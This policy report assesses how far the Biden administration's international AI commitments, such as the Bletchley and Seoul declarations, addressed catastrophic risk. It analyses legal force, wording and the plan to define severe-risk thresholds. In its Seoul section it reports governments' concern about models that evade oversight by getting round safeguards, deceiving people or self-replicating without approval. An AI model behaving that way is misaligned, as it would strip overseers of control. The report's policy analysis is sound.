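# How much the Biden administration's international AI commitments said and did about catastrophic risk

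## What the United States signed, and how to tell whether a commitment has substance

In 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration joined international declarations, codes of conduct, partnerships and talks on artificial intelligence. Some dealt with the most capable AI systems and the worst harms they might cause. Others dealt with privacy, bias, economic development or human rights, and many covered both. Almost none were legally binding on the United States. How sharply US policy changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 depends partly on how much the country had already committed to do about catastrophic risk.

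In this report, frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons made with AI's help, major cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight in a way people cannot readily correct. The texts governments agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul use "severe risk" for the gravest dangers from frontier models. Trustworthiness language is general wording, such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", that covers bias, privacy and rights but names no catastrophic harm.

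Both vocabularies often appear in the same document. Ministers at Seoul wrote that a model able to help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks, and in the same statement they promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI for the good of all", according to the texts in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Counting uses of the word "safety" will not separate the two. The administration did not want them separated either. According to a 2024 overview from Brookings, a Washington think tank, Vice President Kamala Harris rejected a narrow focus on existential risk before the first AI summit, saying that harms to people's rights and well-being "also feel existential" to those who suffer them.

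### The texts of 2023 and 2024

At a summit, a government usually endorses a declaration by letting itself be listed as a participant, and at the United Nations it may simply not object. People loosely call both "signing", so the last column gives what the United States actually did.

| Date | Text | Who joined | The United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct for AI developers | The G7 countries and the EU | Joined |
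| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit, in Britain | 28 countries, China among them, and the EU | Joined |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley chair's statement on safety testing | A smaller group of governments, and leading AI companies | Took part; nobody signed |
| November 2023 (first version February 2023) | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | More than 50 states by the end of 2024 | Wrote and endorsed it |
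| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN members, by consensus | Led the drafting |
| 1 April 2024 | Memorandum on joint work by the US and UK AI safety institutes | The United States and Britain | Signed |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on AI safety science | Ten countries and the EU | Joined |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at launch | No government signed |
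| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Joined |
| 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, led by China | UN members, by consensus | Co-sponsored |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open to states; first signatories included Britain and the EU | Signed, did not ratify |
| 10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, from a summit in Seoul | About 60 states | Endorsed |
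| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN members, by consensus | Joined the consensus |
| 16 November 2024 | Statement on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The US and Chinese presidents | Affirmed by President Biden |
| 20 November 2024 | Mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Founding member and first chair |

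An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The United States and the United Kingdom had both announced theirs by the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States also held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, but they produced no joint document.

### Treaties and political commitments

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. Under Article II of the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. Presidents instead conclude most binding agreements as executive agreements, which can rest on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that a president may sign an agreement, such as the convention, well before it binds the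 country, and that some signed agreements never take effect for the United States.

A political commitment ranks below both. It is a promise between governments that international law does not enforce, so a president can drop it without breaking a treaty or needing a vote. The US government likes political commitments for that reason. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, it praised the flexibility they give it "to memorialize shared understandings, make political commitments," and cooperate where legal rights and duties are unnecessary.

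For half a century Congress had no regular way to learn about such promises. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send it the text of executive agreements, after senators discovered that the executive branch had been making military arrangements without telling them. But the State Department's regulations excluded non-binding commitments, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* records. Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and since 19 September 2023, weeks before the Bletchley summit, the department has had to report what the law calls qualifying non-binding instruments.

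To qualify, an instrument must involve a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity. It must also be one that could reasonably have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or one that the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. In April 2025 a senator made such a request to obtain the arrangements under which El Salvador was holding people the United States had removed. Every month the Secretary must send Congress the qualifying texts with the legal authority for each, and the department must publish most of them within 120 days.

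Under a State Department rule of October 2023, the bureau or agency that negotiated a text first assesses whether it is significant, and the Under Secretary for Political Affairs then approves a monthly list. The factors include the text's importance to relations with another country, its effect on the rights of people in the United States, any need to change US law, any new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and congressional or public interest. Most of these factors weigh against counting a summit declaration on AI as significant, because it gives no American a new right or duty and requires no statute. An official who wanted to report one would have to rely on its diplomatic importance and on public interest.

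The department did report at least one text on AI. The Congressional Research Service lists among the published instruments a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", which is evidently the military declaration in the table or a text that grew out of it. Its inclusion is slightly odd, because the Act exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The department probably reported it because diplomats ran the project. The law-journal note *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* credits the declaration to the State Department's arms control bureau.

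It is harder to establish whether the department also reported the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The Congressional Research Service names only a selection of instruments, so the declarations' absence from its list does not show that they went unreported. The department posts the texts in monthly zip files. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found agreements, instruments and legal authorities spread across four webpages, with no way to search all of them by subject. It counted 88 non-binding instruments that the department had reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 22 of them late. The U.S. Code also excuses the department from publishing the text of an instrument that a depositary or similar body has already published. The U.S. and Chinese governments recorded the statement on nuclear weapons by Biden and President Xi Jinping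 in separate accounts of the meeting. The Act explicitly requires officials to put oral agreements into writing, but this rule covers binding agreements and apparently not political ones such as this one.

In every case it had published up to July 2026, the department cited the president's Article II power to represent the nation in foreign affairs as its legal authority, and it cited no statute. A promise that rests on that power alone lasts only as long as presidents choose to maintain it. Before the 2024 election, Brookings drew the same inference about AI policy as a whole, noting that it was particularly vulnerable to a change of president because the White House had directed it through executive authority.

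### Grading a promise

A promise can have substance without legal force. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) proposed grading international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound. Precision is how clearly the rules define what they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given outsiders, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules.

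An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The State Department described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, so it carried almost no obligation in this sense. Yet it capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent and its stockpile at 300 kilograms for fifteen years, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked compliance on site. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty that required its parties to take "appropriate measures", but it did not require any state to cut back on any chemical. Wording is usually the quickest guide to precision. The Seoul Statement of Intent, for example, lists steps that governments "may" take, several of them only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

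These scales describe how an agreement is built, but not whether it changes anything. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom addressed that question in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties without much threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people supposed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states keep most treaties because most treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Such treaties lack what they called depth, which is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise.

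Suppose, for example, that two countries agree to cut their tariffs by one percentage point. Neither gains much by cheating, so a mild threat of retaliation is enough to make both comply. If they agree to cut tariffs by twenty points, powerful industries in both countries will want to abandon the agreement, and it will survive only if the penalty for cheating is larger than the gain. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement, and a perfect record of compliance may show only that the agreement required little. Even if the United States had kept every AI promise in the table, that would not by itself be impressive. Dropping a shallow promise also changes little in what a government does, however prominently it announces the decision.

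The argument does not extend to problems where nobody gains by defecting, because agreements on these need little depth. Two laboratories that want to compare test results both benefit from using the same test, so an agreement on which test to use is worth having even though it requires little of either. Much of the technical cooperation between AI safety institutes is of this sort.

### Why governments start with soft law

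The best-known defence of weak agreements is Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), which argues that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. By soft law they mean arrangements that fall short on one or more of the three scales, so an imprecise treaty counts as well as a non-binding declaration.

Governments choose nonbinding texts partly because binding ones take longer to negotiate, since the wording may later be held against them. In the United States, a binding text may then need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator is present. Binding terms also take away some of a government's freedom to run its own affairs, especially when they hand decisions to an outside body, and states guard that freedom most closely in matters of security. Softer terms let governments with different interests and different degrees of power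 join the same text, while stricter terms would drive some of them away. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and it is hard to imagine it doing so if the text had provided for inspectors.

Uncertainty is the most persuasive of their reasons in the case of AI. When governments do not yet understand a problem, precise rules may lock in the wrong requirements, while a soft agreement lets them learn before they commit. The Seoul ministers gave roughly this justification, writing that they needed to gather more empirical data on certain risks. This approach worked for ozone. Two years after the vague Vienna Convention, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which set deadlines for cutting specific chemicals.

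Many soft agreements never lead to anything like the Montreal Protocol, though, and nobody can tell from the first text alone which ones will. The defence of soft law is in effect a prediction that firmer steps will follow, so it has to be judged partly on whether they did. In fairness, that judgement should take into account that the Biden administration had less than fifteen months between Bletchley and the end of its term.

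### Five questions, and an arms treaty

The ideas above reduce to five questions that a reader can put to any of the texts:

1. Which harm does it name?
2. Who must act?
3. What must they do, and by when?
4. Who can check?
5. Would the United States have done it anyway?

The first question separates catastrophic risk from trustworthiness language. The second is needed because governments often write sentences that are really directed at companies, or at everyone. The third covers precision, the fourth covers delegation and the parties' own means of checking each other, and the fifth covers depth. There is no separate question about legal obligation because almost nothing in the table was legally binding.

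New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, shows what good answers look like. The harm was nuclear war, and the treaty listed the weapons by type: intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Each government had to reduce its own arsenal to no more than 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The deadline was 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect. Each could check on the other through regular exchanges of data and up to eighteen inspections a year at the other's bases. The treaty was binding, and the US Senate had approved it by 71 votes to 26. It did not score high on everything, because a joint commission handled disputes and no court or outside inspectorate had any power over either side.

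Even this treaty's depth is open to question. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States counted 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537, which was already under the limit. The warhead limit therefore required a real cut from the United States, but only a promise from Russia not to build back up. The United States might have made its cut anyway.

The inspections were a deep commitment, even if the Russian warhead limit was a shallow one, because neither government let the other's officers into its missile bases without a treaty. After an earlier treaty lapsed in December 2009, neither country admitted the other's inspectors for the fourteen months until New START took effect. The two sides suspended visits again in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, and the visits never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in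 February 2026. Depth can vary from clause to clause and from one party to the other, so a single grade for a whole agreement can mislead.

AI commitments have no measure comparable to a count of warheads, so the fifth question needs other evidence, mostly dates, budgets and staff. A promise to do something the United States had already done was probably shallow. For example, leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, three months before the G7 agreed its code of conduct for developers. Domestic law also matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Congress had enacted no statute giving the government broad powers to regulate AI. This limited what any president could promise to make companies do.

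An activity that began before an international commitment may still have depended on it. Officials sometimes act early at home because they know a summit is coming, and a promise made abroad can protect a programme that would otherwise lose its funding. The change of administration in January 2025 offers some check on both possibilities, because the new officials were not bound by their predecessors' promises and had to choose which activities to keep.

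## How the summit declarations described catastrophic risk

About two weeks before Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Bloomberg journalists who had seen a draft reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted other countries to agree in writing that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (also published in Fortune, 2023). The governments agreed, and the word "catastrophic" appears once in the final declaration. It does not appear in the leaders' declaration or the ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul, although the ministers there described some of the dangers much more precisely.

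### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by Britain, mentions catastrophic harm in the fourth of its ten paragraphs, where the governments wrote of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They thought this harm might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI might amplify disinformation.

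The governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of concern, but did not write that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or say how large a catastrophe they had in mind. Their wording on control was even vaguer. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023), the leaked draft had warned that AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". Neither phrase appeared in the final text. The wording may have been softened so that 28 countries could accept it. It may also have reflected the prevailing view at the summit that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled", according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

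The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models as capable as the best of the day, and also "specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Including narrow AI matters most in biology, where a model trained only on genetic sequences might be dangerous even if it couldn't hold a conversation. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, reflected similar reasoning. CSIS points out that it set a lower computing threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological data.

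The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration seem to have put catastrophic risk slightly ahead of the concerns that trustworthiness language usually covers, such as bias, privacy, fairness and transparency. They called all of those concerns "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. In the next paragraph, on frontier AI, they called a deeper understanding of its risks "especially urgent".

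### The two Seoul texts

The Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU agreed in May 2024, names no catastrophic harm. It mentions frontier AI in one sentence, in which the leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of its developers and noted a set of company pledges. Some form of the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity" appears in five of the nine paragraphs. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives and politicians talk, treats the explicit addition of innovation as an early sign of the later turn away from safety. This is a fair reading of the emphasis, since the Seoul leaders raised innovation to equal rank with safety, but they did not introduce it. The Bletchley governments had already written that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

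Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day and described the dangers far more concretely. Paragraph 1.3 of their statement, in the copy published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, concerns a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. It names who might cause harm, what they might do and with what type of weapon, all of which the word "biotechnology" had left out. The word "meaningfully" also sets a rough standard, because a model that only repeated textbook material would presumably not meet it.

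Paragraph 1.4 does the same for loss of control. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model that evades human oversight, and they listed ways it might do so:

- getting round its safeguards
- manipulating and deceiving people
- replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval

Autonomous replication usually means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running there. The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" when describing this danger, but only of capability when describing weapons. The difference makes sense because a terrorist who uses a model supplies the intention, so only the model's capability matters. A model that escapes oversight by itself must also have some tendency to do so, which evaluators would have to test for separately.

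The idea that drafters had cut from the Bletchley text returned within seven months, in more technical language. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the ministerial statement. Its absence may have made agreement easier, but half a year of further research and discussion could explain the change equally well.

The ministers also did not mention cyberattacks, which had been one of the two main concerns at Bletchley, or nuclear weapons, or the possibility that a government might use a model to build its own weapons. The most likely reason is that chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree on. The ministers cited the treaties that ban both, along with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which already requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. No similar treaty bans cyber operations, and many governments conduct them. CSIS noted that delegates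 at Bletchley seemed to discuss only non-state hackers, although many cybersecurity specialists in Washington were worried about China. The ministers accepted no new duty on weapons, but they acknowledged that AI had created another way to cause a harm that most of them were already bound to prevent.

### How much of each text concerns the frontier

The table below sorts paragraphs by subject. A paragraph is "mainly" about frontier AI if its main subject is frontier models or their risks, and "partly" if it mentions frontier AI among other things. The last three columns give word counts.

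| Text | Paragraphs | Mainly on the frontier | Partly | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" | "Trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 19 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The rest of the Bletchley declaration covers the UN's development goals, the uses of AI in schools and hospitals, and help for poorer countries. The rest of the Seoul ministers' statement includes passages on copyright, digital literacy and low-power computer chips.

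These figures are rough. Paragraphs differ in length, and the rule is strict on the Seoul Declaration, whose paragraph on AI safety institutes counts as zero because it does not mention the frontier. Even if that paragraph counted in full, only one in nine of the declaration's paragraphs would be about the frontier, against four in ten at Bletchley. The ministers gave the frontier about a third of their statement, a smaller share than the Bletchley governments had, but described the dangers better. All eight uses of "severe" fall in four paragraphs, and several are in the pledge to define thresholds. Neither "severe" nor "catastrophic" comes with a number of deaths or a sum of damage, so readers can judge what the words mean only from the examples.

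### What the verbs oblige

A summit declaration can describe a danger without promising to do anything about it. Researchers at the University of Toronto have checked every year since 1996 whether G7 governments keep their summit promises, and they start by deciding which sentences count as promises. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to concern something distinct and measurable, look to the future, use a politically binding verb, and bind the governments themselves rather than others.

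The manual then grades verbs as strong ("will", "commit", "are determined to") or weak ("support", "reaffirm", "recognize"). It counts "encourage" as a commitment only in some cases, and never counts "note", "welcome" or "look forward to". Two other verbs matter in the AI texts and can be graded by analogy. "Resolve" is close to "are determined to", and "plan" is close to "intend to", which the manual counts as a commitment.

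There is some evidence that governments are more likely to keep promises whose verbs the manual grades as strong. In its worked example of 29 G20 climate promises, compliance averages about 81 percent for promises with strong verbs and 62 percent for those with weak ones. This doesn't show that strong wording improves compliance, because governments may save their firmest language for things they have already decided to do. In that case, the strongly worded promises would also be the ones that change least.

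American negotiators had another reason to choose mild verbs. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advised them to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in any text that was not meant to be legally binding, and to use "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. The department's treaty office also discouraged "will" because it considered the word ambiguous. The absence of "shall" from a summit declaration therefore shows only that the declaration was a political commitment, and the choice among the milder verbs is more informative.

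In the fifth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, the governments firmly committed to future cooperation on frontier risks, writing "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". But the purpose of that cooperation is "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", so a government that never finds action appropriate has still met this commitment. The sentence binds the governments to little more than continuing to meet and study the problem.

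Two paragraphs later, the declaration encourages "all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. This addresses the danger more directly, since a company's plans for a dangerous model matter more than another conference. But the relevant actors are mostly companies, and no government has to do anything, so the sentence is not a commitment under the Toronto rules.

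The passage on weapons in the Seoul Ministerial Statement opens with "We recognize that such severe risks could be posed", which expresses a belief about AI models but doesn't commit the ministers to any action. The same is true of the passage on evading oversight. These two passages contain the most exact descriptions of catastrophic harm in any of the three texts. Where the ministers did promise something about safety, they mostly used the word "plan", as when they planned to share test data "as appropriate" and to identify thresholds.

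The ministers used stronger verbs outside the safety section of their statement. The word "committed" appears four times, but never in that section. The ministers were committed to supporting an environment for AI-driven innovation, making AI resources more available to researchers, promoting AI education, and advancing AI technologies. The leaders used "we will" once in the Seoul Declaration, to promise to include a wide range of people in conversations about AI governance.

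Ministers may have been willing to use firm language about education because promising to promote it commits a government to almost nothing, so the difference in wording should not be given too much weight. Still, they used a weaker verb for the gravest risks they described.

### The American case for a wider definition

The United States joined all three texts, but its own account of AI safety gave catastrophic risk less prominence than the British hosts wanted. Vice President Kamala Harris gave that account in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the summit's first day. She argued against a narrow focus on extreme risks but did not dismiss them. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with cyberattacks on a scale never seen before and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions".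 She called these threats profound and said they demanded global action. She was blunter about biological weapons than the declaration her government joined that day, though she did not mention loss of control.

Harris then turned to harms that AI was already causing. She described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. In each case she asked whether the harm was not existential for that person or their family, and she asked the same about the harm to democracy if people could no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals, and that AI would be truly safe only if governments managed all of them.

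She also said governments needed to act because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and democracy. She described the voluntary promises that the White House had obtained from AI companies as only an initial step, and she wanted Congress to legislate.

Many people outside government shared Harris's priorities. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that eleven organisations that attended the summit published an open letter objecting to its emphasis on future dangers. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology and signed the letter, feared that this emphasis would distract policymakers from how AI was already affecting people's rights. Some critics also suspected that AI companies liked to discuss distant risks because doing so gave them a large say in the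 rules. CSIS described Harris's speech as a more diplomatic version of these complaints.

The British answer was that governments already had other places to discuss such harms. The G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Global Partnership on AI all worked on AI, but mostly on other aspects of it or only with advanced economies. CSIS lists nine countries at Bletchley that were in none of the three, among them China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. A meeting that included them was a rare chance to discuss frontier models, and a broader agenda would have used up the time. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also argues, in retrospect, that the focus on extreme risks complemented wider work at the United Nations and elsewhere. Another objection came from The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*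 (2023), which called her speech "14 minutes of waffle".

The case for a narrow focus is stronger than Harris allowed, mainly because she used "existential" both for threats to humanity's existence and for disasters in one person's life. Both are serious, but they call for different remedies. A court can free and compensate a wrongly imprisoned father, and a regulator can restore an insurance policy. Nobody can undo an engineered pandemic, so testing and safeguards have to come beforehand. No principle required governments to choose between the two kinds of harm, and Harris's argument works better as a warning that a government that used the word "safety" only for extreme risks could easily neglect the man in prison.

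The British took the speech calmly in public. An official told Reuters that the burst of American announcements was "not necessarily a bad thing", though the hosts would prefer guests not to leave early (RNZ, 2023). Beyond timing, people at Bletchley had a polite but fundamental disagreement about what the problem was, according to *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

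Harris's side had prevailed on wording by May 2024, when the Seoul ministers opened their safety section by calling it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". That was almost exactly Harris's phrase, though they may not have taken it from her. Much of what the administration called AI safety, at home and abroad, was thus never about catastrophic risk, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as catastrophic-risk policy that a later government could abandon.

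### What a written acknowledgement is worth

Critics called the Bletchley Declaration thin from the day it appeared. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized a clear lack of steps towards regulating the technology, though Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, thought it a solid start. "Thin" accurately describes what the declaration required of governments. Its only timetable was a statement that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and it gave no one any monitoring powers. It also required little of the United States, which had already issued its executive order and which announced its own safety institute on the day the declaration came out.

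Defenders of the Bletchley Declaration pointed to the range of countries that signed it. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) claimed that 28 countries, including China, had agreed for the first time on the risks of frontier AI and the need for international action. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says China's participation had been highly uncertain and calls the agreement a notable shift between the United States and China. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, was heartened that countries from Kenya to the United States to China had accepted the same priorities, but he added that the test would be whether the governments cooperated on concrete steps afterwards.

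Scientists from the US and China were willing to go much further than their governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are unofficial meetings. In 2023 participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In 2024 they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The Bletchley sentence seems weak by comparison, although scientists who sign such statements don't have to fund what they call for.

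When a government accepts in writing that catastrophic harm is possible, the main benefit is that officials who want to work on the problem no longer have to win that argument first. Something similar seems to have happened in China. After Bletchley and the creation of the first safety institutes, a group of well-connected Chinese experts built CnAISDA, an organisation that could take part in international talks on frontier risks and still suit domestic politics, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. The order of events does not prove that the declaration was the cause, since the new institutes abroad also gave China a reason to want a counterpart.

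The declaration also led to shared research. The governments had put a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks on their agenda, and a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio released an interim report at the Seoul summit. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of more than 90 experts, followed in January. This was a modest result, but anyone can verify that the report exists, while the pledge to "intensify and sustain" cooperation is too vague to check.

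Acknowledging a risk does not settle how much it matters compared with growth, military advantage or the next election, and it does not commit a government to sign the next declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China stayed out of the Seoul Declaration six months after Bletchley, then signed the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. A government can also stop acting on an acknowledgement without retracting it. The Bletchley Declaration has no withdrawal procedure because it contains no obligations to withdraw from. When the British government updated its page for the declaration in February 2025, less than a month after Trump returned to office, the page still listed the United States among the countries represented.

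## The promise to define thresholds for severe risk

Only one of the promises on frontier risk that the Biden administration joined came close to being a task with a deadline. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

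A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a model needs safeguards, or at which its developer must not build or release it. If governments had agreed on one, they would have had a common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release as it stands.

The ministers promised much less than that. In paragraph 1.2 they acknowledged only that they had a "role" in identifying thresholds, alongside companies, civil society, academics and the international community. In paragraph W3, which contains the plan and the date, they did not promise to agree on anything with each other. A government could have helped to draft a proposal, circulated it and then dropped it without breaking its promise.

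Britain, which co-chaired the summit, announced a stronger commitment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", although the same press release later correctly described an "ambition of developing proposals". Most people repeated the stronger version. A British minister's statement to Parliament, copied in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*, said countries had agreed "to set thresholds", and Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, went further still.

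The ministers wrote about risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so a developer with good enough safeguards could still release a model that crossed one of their thresholds. The thresholds therefore differ from "red lines", which in AI policy usually means capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds.

### What a usable threshold contains

To affect what a developer does, a threshold must specify a capability, a test for it, a result that counts as too high, and a consequence. Other industries can often set a limit on the harm itself instead of on a capability. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. A month after the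 Seoul summit, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) were still asking in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* what level of risk was acceptable.

Suppose some governments wanted a capability threshold for help with biological weapons, and began from the Seoul phrase about a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors. The capability might be guiding people without specialist training through difficult laboratory work. Researchers could not test this on a real weapon, so they would use harmless organisms that require similar skills. They would recruit 200 volunteers and give half of them the internet, and the other half the internet and the model with its safeguards switched off. If the model raised the share of volunteers who succeeded by more than a level set by the governments, say ten percentage points, its developer would have to notify a government institute, and could not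 release the model until outside testers had tried and failed to get the same help from the safeguarded version.

These numbers are only illustrative, but measurement uncertainty would be a difficulty for any real threshold too. If five of the 100 volunteers without the model succeed, and fifteen of the 100 with it, the measured gain is exactly ten points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from two to eighteen points.

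The governments therefore have to decide how to treat a model when the trial doesn't settle whether it is over the threshold. If a model counts as over unless the trial rules out a gain of more than ten points, nine successes in the group with the model are enough to stop the release. If it counts as over only when the trial rules out a gain of less than ten points, the developer can release it after as many as 24 successes. Officials who agree on a ten-point threshold could still disagree about any result from nine to 24 successes.

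| Part | Worked example | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Guiding untrained people through difficult laboratory work | Meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Test | Trial with 200 volunteers | None, but a plan to collaborate on testing guidelines |
| Level | Ten percentage points, with a rule for uncertain results | "Meaningfully" |
| Consequence | Notice to a government institute, and no release until safeguards hold | "Appropriate mitigations", undefined |

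The ministers had thus supplied the capability and left the other three parts for the nine months before Paris.

### From Seoul to Paris

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did the most visible work. In July 2024 it opened a consultation that asked how governments could set thresholds and what should happen when a system exceeds one (*Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Forty-five people took part.

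A survey followed in September and October, and 166 of the 379 experts invited took part. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked them to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and more mildly opposed letting governments do so (−0.42). They disagreed about whether a capability threshold should decide when a developer pauses its work. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

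Answers also varied by sector. Respondents outside industry thought a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should tell an independent public body (1.33), while private-sector respondents were lukewarm (0.5). The survey was useful groundwork for a negotiation, but it proposed no thresholds, and its full results came out in August 2025, six months after the summit they might have informed.

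The clearest American contribution was hosting the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* described the network's work as "on the road to" the French summit. At the meeting, the members issued a six-point *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They suggested estimating risk against "specified evaluation criteria, such as tolerance levels or thresholds", but named no threshold and kept each member's "flexibility" to assess risks in its own way. The statement was mainly a European and British product, since according to the European Commission its AI Office coordinated the drafting with the UK.

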